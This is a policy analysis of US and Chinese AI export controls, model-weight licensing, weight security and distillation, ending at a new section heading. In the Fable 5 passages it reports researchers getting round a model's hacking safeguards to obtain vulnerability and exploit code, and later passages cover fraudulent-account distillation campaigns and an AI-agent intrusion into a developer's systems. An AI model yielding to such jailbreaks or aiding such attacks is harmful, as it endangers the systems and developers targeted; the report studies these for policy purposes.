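Nvidia objects that the renting rule pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei by cutting off their access, and critics of the controls as a whole make the same argument. Huawei can then spend the extra revenue on better chips, and its new customers' engineers find and fix faults in its software, which makes other companies more willing to switch.

Chinese chipmakers are gaining customers. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to Chinese data centres, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei 28%. These figures come from the research firm IDC and appear in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China* (2026). The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

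But a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that China has more computing power than it would have had without the controls. IDC's figures imply that total shipments grew only about 5%, so Chinese chips mostly replaced Nvidia's. IDC also counts a weak chip the same as a powerful one. Nvidia's H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak speed, while Huawei's 2026 production averages 59%. This helps explain why Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of new computing power before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The comparison would look very different if the United States had let Nvidia sell its best chips instead of the H20.

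Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, replies that Beijing chose self-sufficiency long before the chip controls. Feith, who is at the Hudson Institute and wants stricter controls, points out that China built strong industries in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American restrictions. Beijing also held back H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell, which is even better evidence for his view.

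His examples show that China would have tried to build its own chip industry even without the controls, but not that it would have done so as quickly. Chinese companies and their government also want different things. The companies lobbied Beijing to let them buy H200s, and many still prefer Nvidia's software. The controls probably drove customers to Huawei whom Beijing would otherwise have had to persuade or force to switch.

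For now, more customers wouldn't help Huawei make many more chips. SMIC is already running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for new chips, according to The Straits Times. Extra orders can raise prices and encourage investment, but they can't increase the supply of HBM this year or get SMIC the machines it isn't allowed to buy. The critics' argument therefore depends mostly on what happens later. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry in its AI chips from 2030, partly to get round the limits of its older machines, and much of the equipment for this is outside the American controls.

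To settle the argument, researchers would have to compare China's total computing power over many years with what it would have had if Nvidia had been free to sell there. Nobody can observe that alternative, but the halt in H20 sales between April and July 2025 offers a partial test. If Huawei's customers and suppliers made large new commitments during those months and kept them afterwards, that would support the critics. Researchers would also need to compare AI chips with another Chinese industry that received similar state support but faced no American controls. They would have to consider controls on chips and on chipmaking equipment separately, because letting Nvidia sell freely would take orders from Huawei, while letting SMIC buy better machines would help Huawei fill its orders.

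## Export licences for model weights in the United States and China

Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so a Chinese company that is short of chips could gain a lot from a copy of a rival's weights. Chip controls can't prevent that. The United States tried to require export licences for the models themselves, first with a rule in January 2025 and then with a letter to a single company in June 2026. China published a draft rule that October. None of these measures currently requires anyone to hold a licence.

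### Category 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, to the Commerce Control List as category 4E091. According to Mondaq, the category applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more, counting any later training such as fine-tuning. A developer running 10,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed would need about 293 days to reach that threshold. BIS did not think any existing model had reached it, but expected some to do so soon.

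Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. Companies from the 18 close partners could use a licence exception, and BIS presumed denial for most other recipients. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign developers trained on controlled American chips, through a new version of the foreign direct product rule. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* listed it as a red flag for cloud companies if certain foreign-owned customers wanted computing power to train a model in this category, presumably because the customers would then download the finished weights.

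BIS excluded three kinds of weights from the category. The first was published weights. The second was private weights made by training someone else's published model further, provided the extra training came to no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training, whichever was higher. A company starting from a published model of 3 × 10^26 operations could add about 3 × 10^25. The third was the weights of any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model below that figure would drop out of the category.

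The exclusion for weaker closed models was sensible in principle, since refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can download a better model. But BIS compared models by the number of operations used to train them, which is only a rough guide to ability. An inefficiently trained published model could therefore have exempted a much more capable, efficiently trained closed model from the licence requirement.

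Because the rule excluded published weights, a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one company in India could legally have published them for everyone in the world. Few developers of closed models would do this, since they earn their money by keeping the weights private, but the rule did nothing to discourage it.

BIS never enforced any of this, so nobody knows how many developers would have applied for licences or how BIS would have checked their figures. When it dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, BIS left 4E091 in the regulations. National Law Review wrote in July 2026 that Commerce could revive the category without a new rule or any notice. The November 2026 rule removed the category.

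### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

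Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded with an is-informed letter, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any foreign person. The EAR's definition of a foreign person includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the letter also covered some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq.

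Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It also argued that no developer could release anything if regulators recalled a model for every narrow flaw in its safeguards.

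David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

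The government has been less specific. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and that such assessments were CAISI's job. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said BIS had not needed to consult other departments, although it does so for an ordinary licence.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which covered only Mythos and exempted a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first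 letter. Access to Mythos at first remained limited to approved American organisations.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's first letter cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

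The military-intelligence provision is a poor fit for an order that covered every foreigner, including Canadians. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The emerging-technologies provision looks broader, but Commerce still has to show that a customer who uses a model has received an export.

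The EAR treat technology as exported mainly when a company sends it abroad or releases it to a foreign person inside the United States. The law calls the second a "deemed export" because it treats the release as a shipment to that person's home country. Model weights can be exported either way. If Anthropic sent the file to Toronto, or let a Canadian engineer open it in an American office, it would be handing over the technology itself. But Fable's customers never received the weights. They sent prompts to a server, which ran the model and sent back text.

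BIS's advisory opinions had treated this kind of remote use as a service, as they did with rented chips, and were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, nor is "theoretical or potential access" to technology. Mayer Brown therefore calls two parts of the letter new. Commerce seemed to treat a model, rather than its weights or source code, as the controlled technology, and it treated access to the model as an export.

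The government could answer that access leaks the technology, because a competitor that asks enough questions can use the replies for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule exempts "object code", the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a patient engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't count as a release, distillation arguably shouldn't either. The comparison seems fair, but BIS chose to exempt object code and could write a different rule for models.

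Another theory, which Rozenshtein discusses, is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled, so working exploit code might qualify. This is more convincing than treating all access as an export, but it justifies only much narrower restrictions. It would not explain why a French customer needed a licence to ask Fable for a recipe, unless the safeguards were so weak that Commerce had to block everything to be sure of blocking the exploit code.

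Category 4E091, which was still in the regulations that June, would not have solved Commerce's problem because it covered model weights, and Anthropic was not sending weights to customers.

### The lawsuit and what followed

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers, sued the US government. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and it had been using Fable to build its product. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm. Legion asked the court to strike down the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. It also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law largely protects.

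Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed the order that Legion wanted the court to cancel. The court does not seem to have ruled on the merits, so whether access is an export remains unsettled. Anthropic was in a better position to bring a test case, but it chose to negotiate. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, and it changed its privacy policy to let it collect information about users' nationality. If it does collect this information, it might be able to obey a similar order without cutting off Americans.

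Other developers have probably noticed that the government can use export controls to restrict a model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had invited companies to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was voluntary. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not take part. It is hard to call the scheme voluntary if companies that decline may face export controls. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its new models first to a small group of approved partners, at the government's request.

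BIS could replace such letters with a published rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS wants to control quickly, once the government has decided which model features concern it. As of early December 2026, the closest thing to a control on models is the November rule on renting. Jones Day notes that this rule can require a licence when a data centre abroad trains or supplies models for Chinese companies. The requirement applies to the chips rather than the model.

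### China's draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the entry for large models. A developer would need a licence to export a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests:

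- Training took at least 10^26 operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, which here means weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The "core technology" covers the finished weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it faster. A separate entry would require a licence for some models trained on data that the state classes as important, regardless of the model's size. The draft would ban the export of models trained on the more sensitive "core data".

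The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), works through the ways in which one restricted model could reach foreign users. Combined with the ministries' statements on open weights, its analysis gives these results:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Through an interface, website or app run from China | Not an export |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or laptop | Not an export |
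| From the developer's own servers abroad | Export, with automatic licensing likely |
| As weights that a foreign customer runs itself | Export, with a licence |
| As newly released open weights | Automatic licensing |
| As weights that are already public | Not controlled |

China and the United States took opposite positions on access. According to Lutnick's letter, a Canadian who typed a question into Fable in June 2026 was receiving an export. Under the draft, the developer of a restricted Chinese model would not need a licence to let the same person use it through a website.

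The difference is consistent with each government's concerns. ChinaTalk (2026) groups the Chinese rules on large models with those that mainly protect intellectual property. A company that sells a model's answers abroad keeps its secrets, except for what competitors can learn through distillation, so officials have little reason to stop the sales. Lutnick's letter was about hacking, and a hacker can use a model's answers without having its weights.

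China's proposed controls exempt weights that are already public, but the first publication of a new model above the thresholds would still need clearance. The state-run Global Times promises "immediate approval upon filing" in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. If approval is automatic, the ministry would gain little beyond advance notice of each release, but officials could use the same procedure to stop a release if they changed their minds.

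The draft is not final. The consultation closed on 15 November, but on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) still described the changes as proposed, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*. Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, and it applies until the final list takes effect. It covers transfers of control to a foreign owner, as in Meta's attempted purchase of the start-up Manus. The ministry can use these registrations, which are not licences, to see who is exporting what before it settles the rules.

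ChinaTalk notes that developers also have a reason to publish large models quickly, since anything public before the rules take effect stays exempt.

### Comparing the thresholds

Suppose a developer builds a model with two trillion weights as a "mixture of experts", a design that divides the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word fragment, or token. Say that 50 billion weights are active at a time, and that the developer trains the model on 40 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights:

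6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

Training the model would take 12% of 10^26 operations, or about 35 days on 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The model would need a licence under China's draft because of its size, but 4E091 would not have applied to it. To reach 10^26 operations with the same design, the developer would have to train it on about 333 trillion tokens.

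Small changes to the design alter the result:

| Total weights | Active weights | Training operations (40 trillion tokens) | At least 10^26? | At least two trillion weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 trillion | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 1.9 trillion | 50 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | No | No |
| 500 billion | 500 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 4.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

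The parameter test seems to suit China's own developers. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations by October 2026, so the compute test alone would have covered no released Chinese model. Four Chinese models had more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, and one could stop at 1.9 trillion and probably lose very little, much as Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the American limits.

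A fixed compute threshold has a similar weakness. As training becomes more efficient, a model as capable as one that once needed a licence could be trained with fewer than the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The number of operations used to train a model is also hard to check. BIS can calculate a chip's TPP from a datasheet, but outsiders can't work out the number of training operations from the finished model. A regulator would need the developer's own records, and the developer would know how low the figure had to be to avoid needing a licence. The number of parameters is easier to check if an official can examine the model file.

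China's top-ten test doesn't go out of date, since any ranking always has a top ten. But the draft names no ranking body and lists several kinds of ranking, including overall performance, safety, training efficiency and how often people use the model. These rankings differ, and a modest model could qualify because it is cheap and popular. A high rank may also have little to do with danger. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end coding, but in the British and American government tests it never gained full control of a target through the browser flaws.

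Testing for the dangerous ability would be closer to the purpose of a control, but it would take longer than counting weights. Officials would also need access to the model before release, which the June executive order provides for. The testers would have to decide how much help to a hacker is too much, which is hard to judge. In the argument over Fable, the government and Anthropic reviewed the same jailbreak and disagreed.

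### What a licence can reach

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, criticised the June letter, arguing that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The shutdown of Fable suggests that a company can also be a chokepoint. Anthropic controlled access to the weights, so a letter to Anthropic was enough to cut off every user worldwide within hours. BIS took far longer to stop Megaspeed from buying chips.

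The letter worked quickly, but it cut off people defending computer systems along with any attackers. It also couldn't withdraw Kimi K2.7, which, according to Anthropic, could write the same exploit code. The letter alarmed foreign customers too. At the G7 summit that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, according to National Law Review. Customers worried about losing access can choose a downloadable model instead, and many of the best are Chinese.

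Controls would be harder to enforce on copying weights than on access to a model. Officials can check that a public service is off by trying to use it. If a developer copies its weights to a data centre abroad, probably nobody outside the two sites will notice, so the control depends on the developer applying for a licence when one is required. Large developers probably would, since they need government contracts, new chips and permission for future releases.

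A licence requirement can constrain a company that still holds its weights, has something to lose and is within the government's jurisdiction. Both the American category and the Chinese draft exclude weights that are already public. Once weights are public, officials have no single company to regulate, and anyone with a copy can keep running it whether or not the developer had permission to release it.

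## Theft and imitation of models that have not been released

A licence requirement constrains only people who comply with it. The June 2026 letters cut off Fable's foreign users because Anthropic obeyed them, but someone who copies the weights from Anthropic's servers won't apply to BIS for a licence. Control of private weights therefore depends mostly on the developer's security.

### What the taker gets

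A thief who copies a model's weights file gets the whole model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, which they may be able to work out from the weights. They can also train the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't see what they do with it or switch it off.

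The size of the file gives the developer some protection. A model with two trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying it takes:

16 × 10^12 ÷ 10^9 = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to 10 million bits a second, copying the weights takes about 18 days, and somebody may notice. But the limit has to leave room for customers' answers. A service that produces 500,000 word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, sends out 16 million bits a second, which is more than the limit allows. This may be partly why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

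An insider can help steal a model's weights, but can also leak training methods and design know-how, which are the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). A person can pass on some of this knowledge in a brief conversation or pick it up from a glimpse of a screen. The recipient still has to train a model, but better methods reduce the number of chips needed, so the knowledge should be especially valuable to a company that can't buy enough of them.

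A company can acquire some of a stronger model's abilities by distilling it through ordinary queries. It can train its own model on the stronger model's answers, or have the stronger model write practice problems or grade the weaker model's attempts. The company needs a decent model to start from, and that model improves mostly in the areas the queries covered. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it is disputed.

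A developer can also cut off someone who is querying its model, but not someone who is running a stolen copy. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a credential that let them use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

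### RAND's five security levels

The "security levels" that developers and policymakers now use come from a 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to obtain model weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Example of a required measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
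| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
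| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, except in production |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. A developer can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more on another, because good software security doesn't protect against a bribed employee. The lists are only a rough guide, so a company could implement everything on the SL3 list and still lose its weights to a criminal group.

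RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected developers to need help from the national security agencies to reach it. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The public record does little to settle the disagreement, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

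*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first version of detailed requirements for AI data centres. IFP has also proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

### Where the developers say they stand

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), and is not the same as RAND's SL3. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that ASL-3 safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Previously the footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from this requirement.

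Anthropic's August 2026 risk report kept those limits, according to a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said that no frontier developer could currently stop such states. If that is right, American developers can't promise to keep their weights from a determined Chinese intelligence operation, even though China is the main target of the chip controls.

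The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing traffic and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. Anthropic removed the caveats on six of the controls from the public version and did not say which six. It has good reason not to tell thieves where the weaknesses are, but the omission means outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) rewrote its safety policy, saying that it had achieved ASL-3 at reasonable cost but that higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it would otherwise fall behind. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible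 Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, and thinks it should be trying very hard to meet its own recommendation. That criticism seems fair, because if every developer waits for the others, a recommendation changes nothing unless a government enforces it.

Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It still would not promise a specific level of protection against future attackers.

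OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. These frameworks set out what the companies intend to do, but developers' actual security levels are not public, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, had to estimate them.

### The October 2026 intrusion

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral showed that an intruder can get far into a developer's systems without reaching its models. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for a few days to break into Anthropic and failed, but its AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages.

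Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached the source code or the weights. Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in their own version, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and Cathedral sells cyber-security. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, said Cathedral had "found something big" and that Anthropic could have done much better.

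Infobae compares the case with two others. In July, three researchers at Hacktron AI started from OpenAI's public developer forum and reached its internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a television in an executive meeting room. Infobae concludes that the developers guard their models closely and that none of the three incidents breached that protection.

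No weights were lost, but this doesn't show that the defences around them work, because an intruder who stops at the sales software hasn't tested them. The incidents may also have exposed the kind of know-how RAND worries about. According to Infobae, some of the messages Cathedral reached were about Anthropic's most advanced models, and OpenAI's repository held internal code. RAND notes that a company can keep its weights in one well-guarded place, but its methods are spread across documents, code, messages and people's heads.

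### Sixteen million questions

Distillation doesn't require breaking in. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Developer | Exchanges | What it was after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
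| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' prompts with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but it comes from a competitor that has campaigned for chip controls.

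OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier in a memo to the House select committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to avoid detection, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI also described suspicious use by other Chinese model providers and by university laboratories, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

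DeepSeek denied an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper on R1, its first well-known reasoning model, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have included text written by AI. The reply covers R1 but not what Anthropic says it found later.

### How much the developers gained

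The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the Chinese models improved. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of a training run of 40 trillion. The answers could not have replaced ordinary training, but developers finish a model with much smaller amounts of carefully chosen text, and good answers can matter a lot at that stage.

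ai.rud.is describes an experiment that bears on this. Anthropic trained base models on transcripts from its own service, with and without its defences against distillation. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, which implies that unprotected transcripts do help with both. The results for biology were mixed. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in abilities the company considers high-risk. All three developers collected far more than that, but to measure what they gained, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers.

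Anthropic goes further and says that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Its own figures don't establish this, least of all for DeepSeek, which accounts for under 1% of the exchanges. The company also argues that distilling on this scale requires advanced chips, so that the practice strengthens the case for controlling them. The final training step needs few chips. For a model with 50 billion active weights, one pass over 26 billion tokens takes:

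6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2.6 × 10^10) ≈ 7.8 × 10^21 operations

A thousand H100s at 40% of peak speed could do that in about five and a half hours. Anthropic's argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, in which the developer's own model has to attempt each task many times, and for building the base model. Chip controls can slow both, but they can do little to stop a company that already has a good model from improving it with answers from someone else's model.

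### The American legal response

American law deals with theft more easily than with distillation. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime, whether a thief copies the weights or an employee sells the training methods. Someone who distils a model receives only answers that the developer's service sent them. Anthropic accuses the three companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, but a contract is hard to enforce against a company in China that signed up through a reseller under a false name.

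Export law might help if BIS treated access to a model as an export, as the June letters did, but no court has endorsed that reading. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) calls distillation a way around the chip controls. Distillation does have that effect because it saves computing, but it doesn't require the transfer of any controlled chip.

Mahmood, a policy researcher, told the same House committee in April 2026 that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation. If the government acts, the resellers may be a better target than the developers, because the United States already denies the developers its best chips, while the resellers need payment services and accounts with American cloud companies and could lose both.

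### The cost to researchers and users

Stricter security makes research slower. RAND expected SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Developers can reduce the slowdown by letting researchers run experiments through an interface that never shows them the weights. This should work well for routine tests, but less well for research that requires examining or changing the weights in unanticipated ways.

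Users bear most of the burden of the defences against distillation. Anthropic has tightened checks in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters often used those programmes to open accounts. It also shows users a summary in place of the model's reasoning, and on Fable 5 a smaller model rewrites much of the text between the steps of a task. Honest customers therefore see less of how the model reached its answer, which makes mistakes harder to trace. Even so, Anthropic describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

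Customers also lose privacy, because Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none. It mainly wants to catch hackers and weapon-makers whose requests look harmless one at a time. It has also caught people using stolen accounts to attack the accounts' owners, so some customers will benefit from the change. A hospital or a bank with strict rules about its records may have to use a different model.

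Each of these defences also makes stealing the weights more attractive. The August risk report predicts that tighter customer checks and better protection against distillation will make it harder to use a model without its safeguards, but a thief who has the weights avoids these obstacles. A developer that blocks distillation without improving the security of its weights may therefore give a determined rival more reason to steal them.

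## What can be controlled after weights are published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get the file without stealing it. Neither the developer nor a government can then get it back, because the file is quick to copy and one server is often enough to run it.

### Copying and running the file

Take a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits, or one byte, each. The file is one terabyte. Over a data centre connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes:

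8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^10 = 800 seconds ≈ 13 minutes

A government that wanted to recall a published model would have to find every copy, including those on disconnected drives and in countries that won't help. If everyone who had the file passed it to one new person every 13 minutes, one copy would become 1,024 in a little over two hours. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing a release would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online.

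The weights also have to fit in the memory of the chips that run them. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory (141 per chip), which is enough to hold the weights and leaves 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. A group that can't afford to buy a server can rent one, and eight H200s are only about 1% of the threshold at which supplying rented chips to Chinese companies needs a licence.

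Chip controls can hardly stop a small group that needs one server for a weekend. But a security ministry would need 80,000 H200s to run 10,000 of these servers at once, which together have about as much computing power as Huawei's whole site in Inner Mongolia.

### From the LLaMA leak to Kimi K3

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights. The licence forbade commercial use. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. They spread through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. Meta sent copyright complaints about some copies and download tools, but people kept sharing the files. Within weeks programmers had the smallest model running on laptops. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost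 anyone who wanted it, including most businesses.

The leading open models of 2026 are more than ten times larger, and their developers publish them deliberately. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell it. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* gives its size as 753 billion weights, while Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, gives 744 billion. CAISI tested the 8-bit version, which seems to be the one Z.ai runs for its own customers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company trained it to work at 4 bits per weight, so its file is less than twice the size of the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2.

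| Model | Weights | Bits per weight | File size | Time to copy at 10 gigabits a second | Fits in one server with eight H200s? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA (largest, 2023) | 65 billion | 16 | 130 GB | 2 minutes | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | About 750 billion | 8 | 750 GB | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 19 minutes | No |

Kimi K3 fits in a server with eight B300s, which have more than 2,000 gigabytes of memory in total, and Dell lists such a server as compatible. Two linked H200 servers would also have enough memory.

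### Published material and the encryption cases

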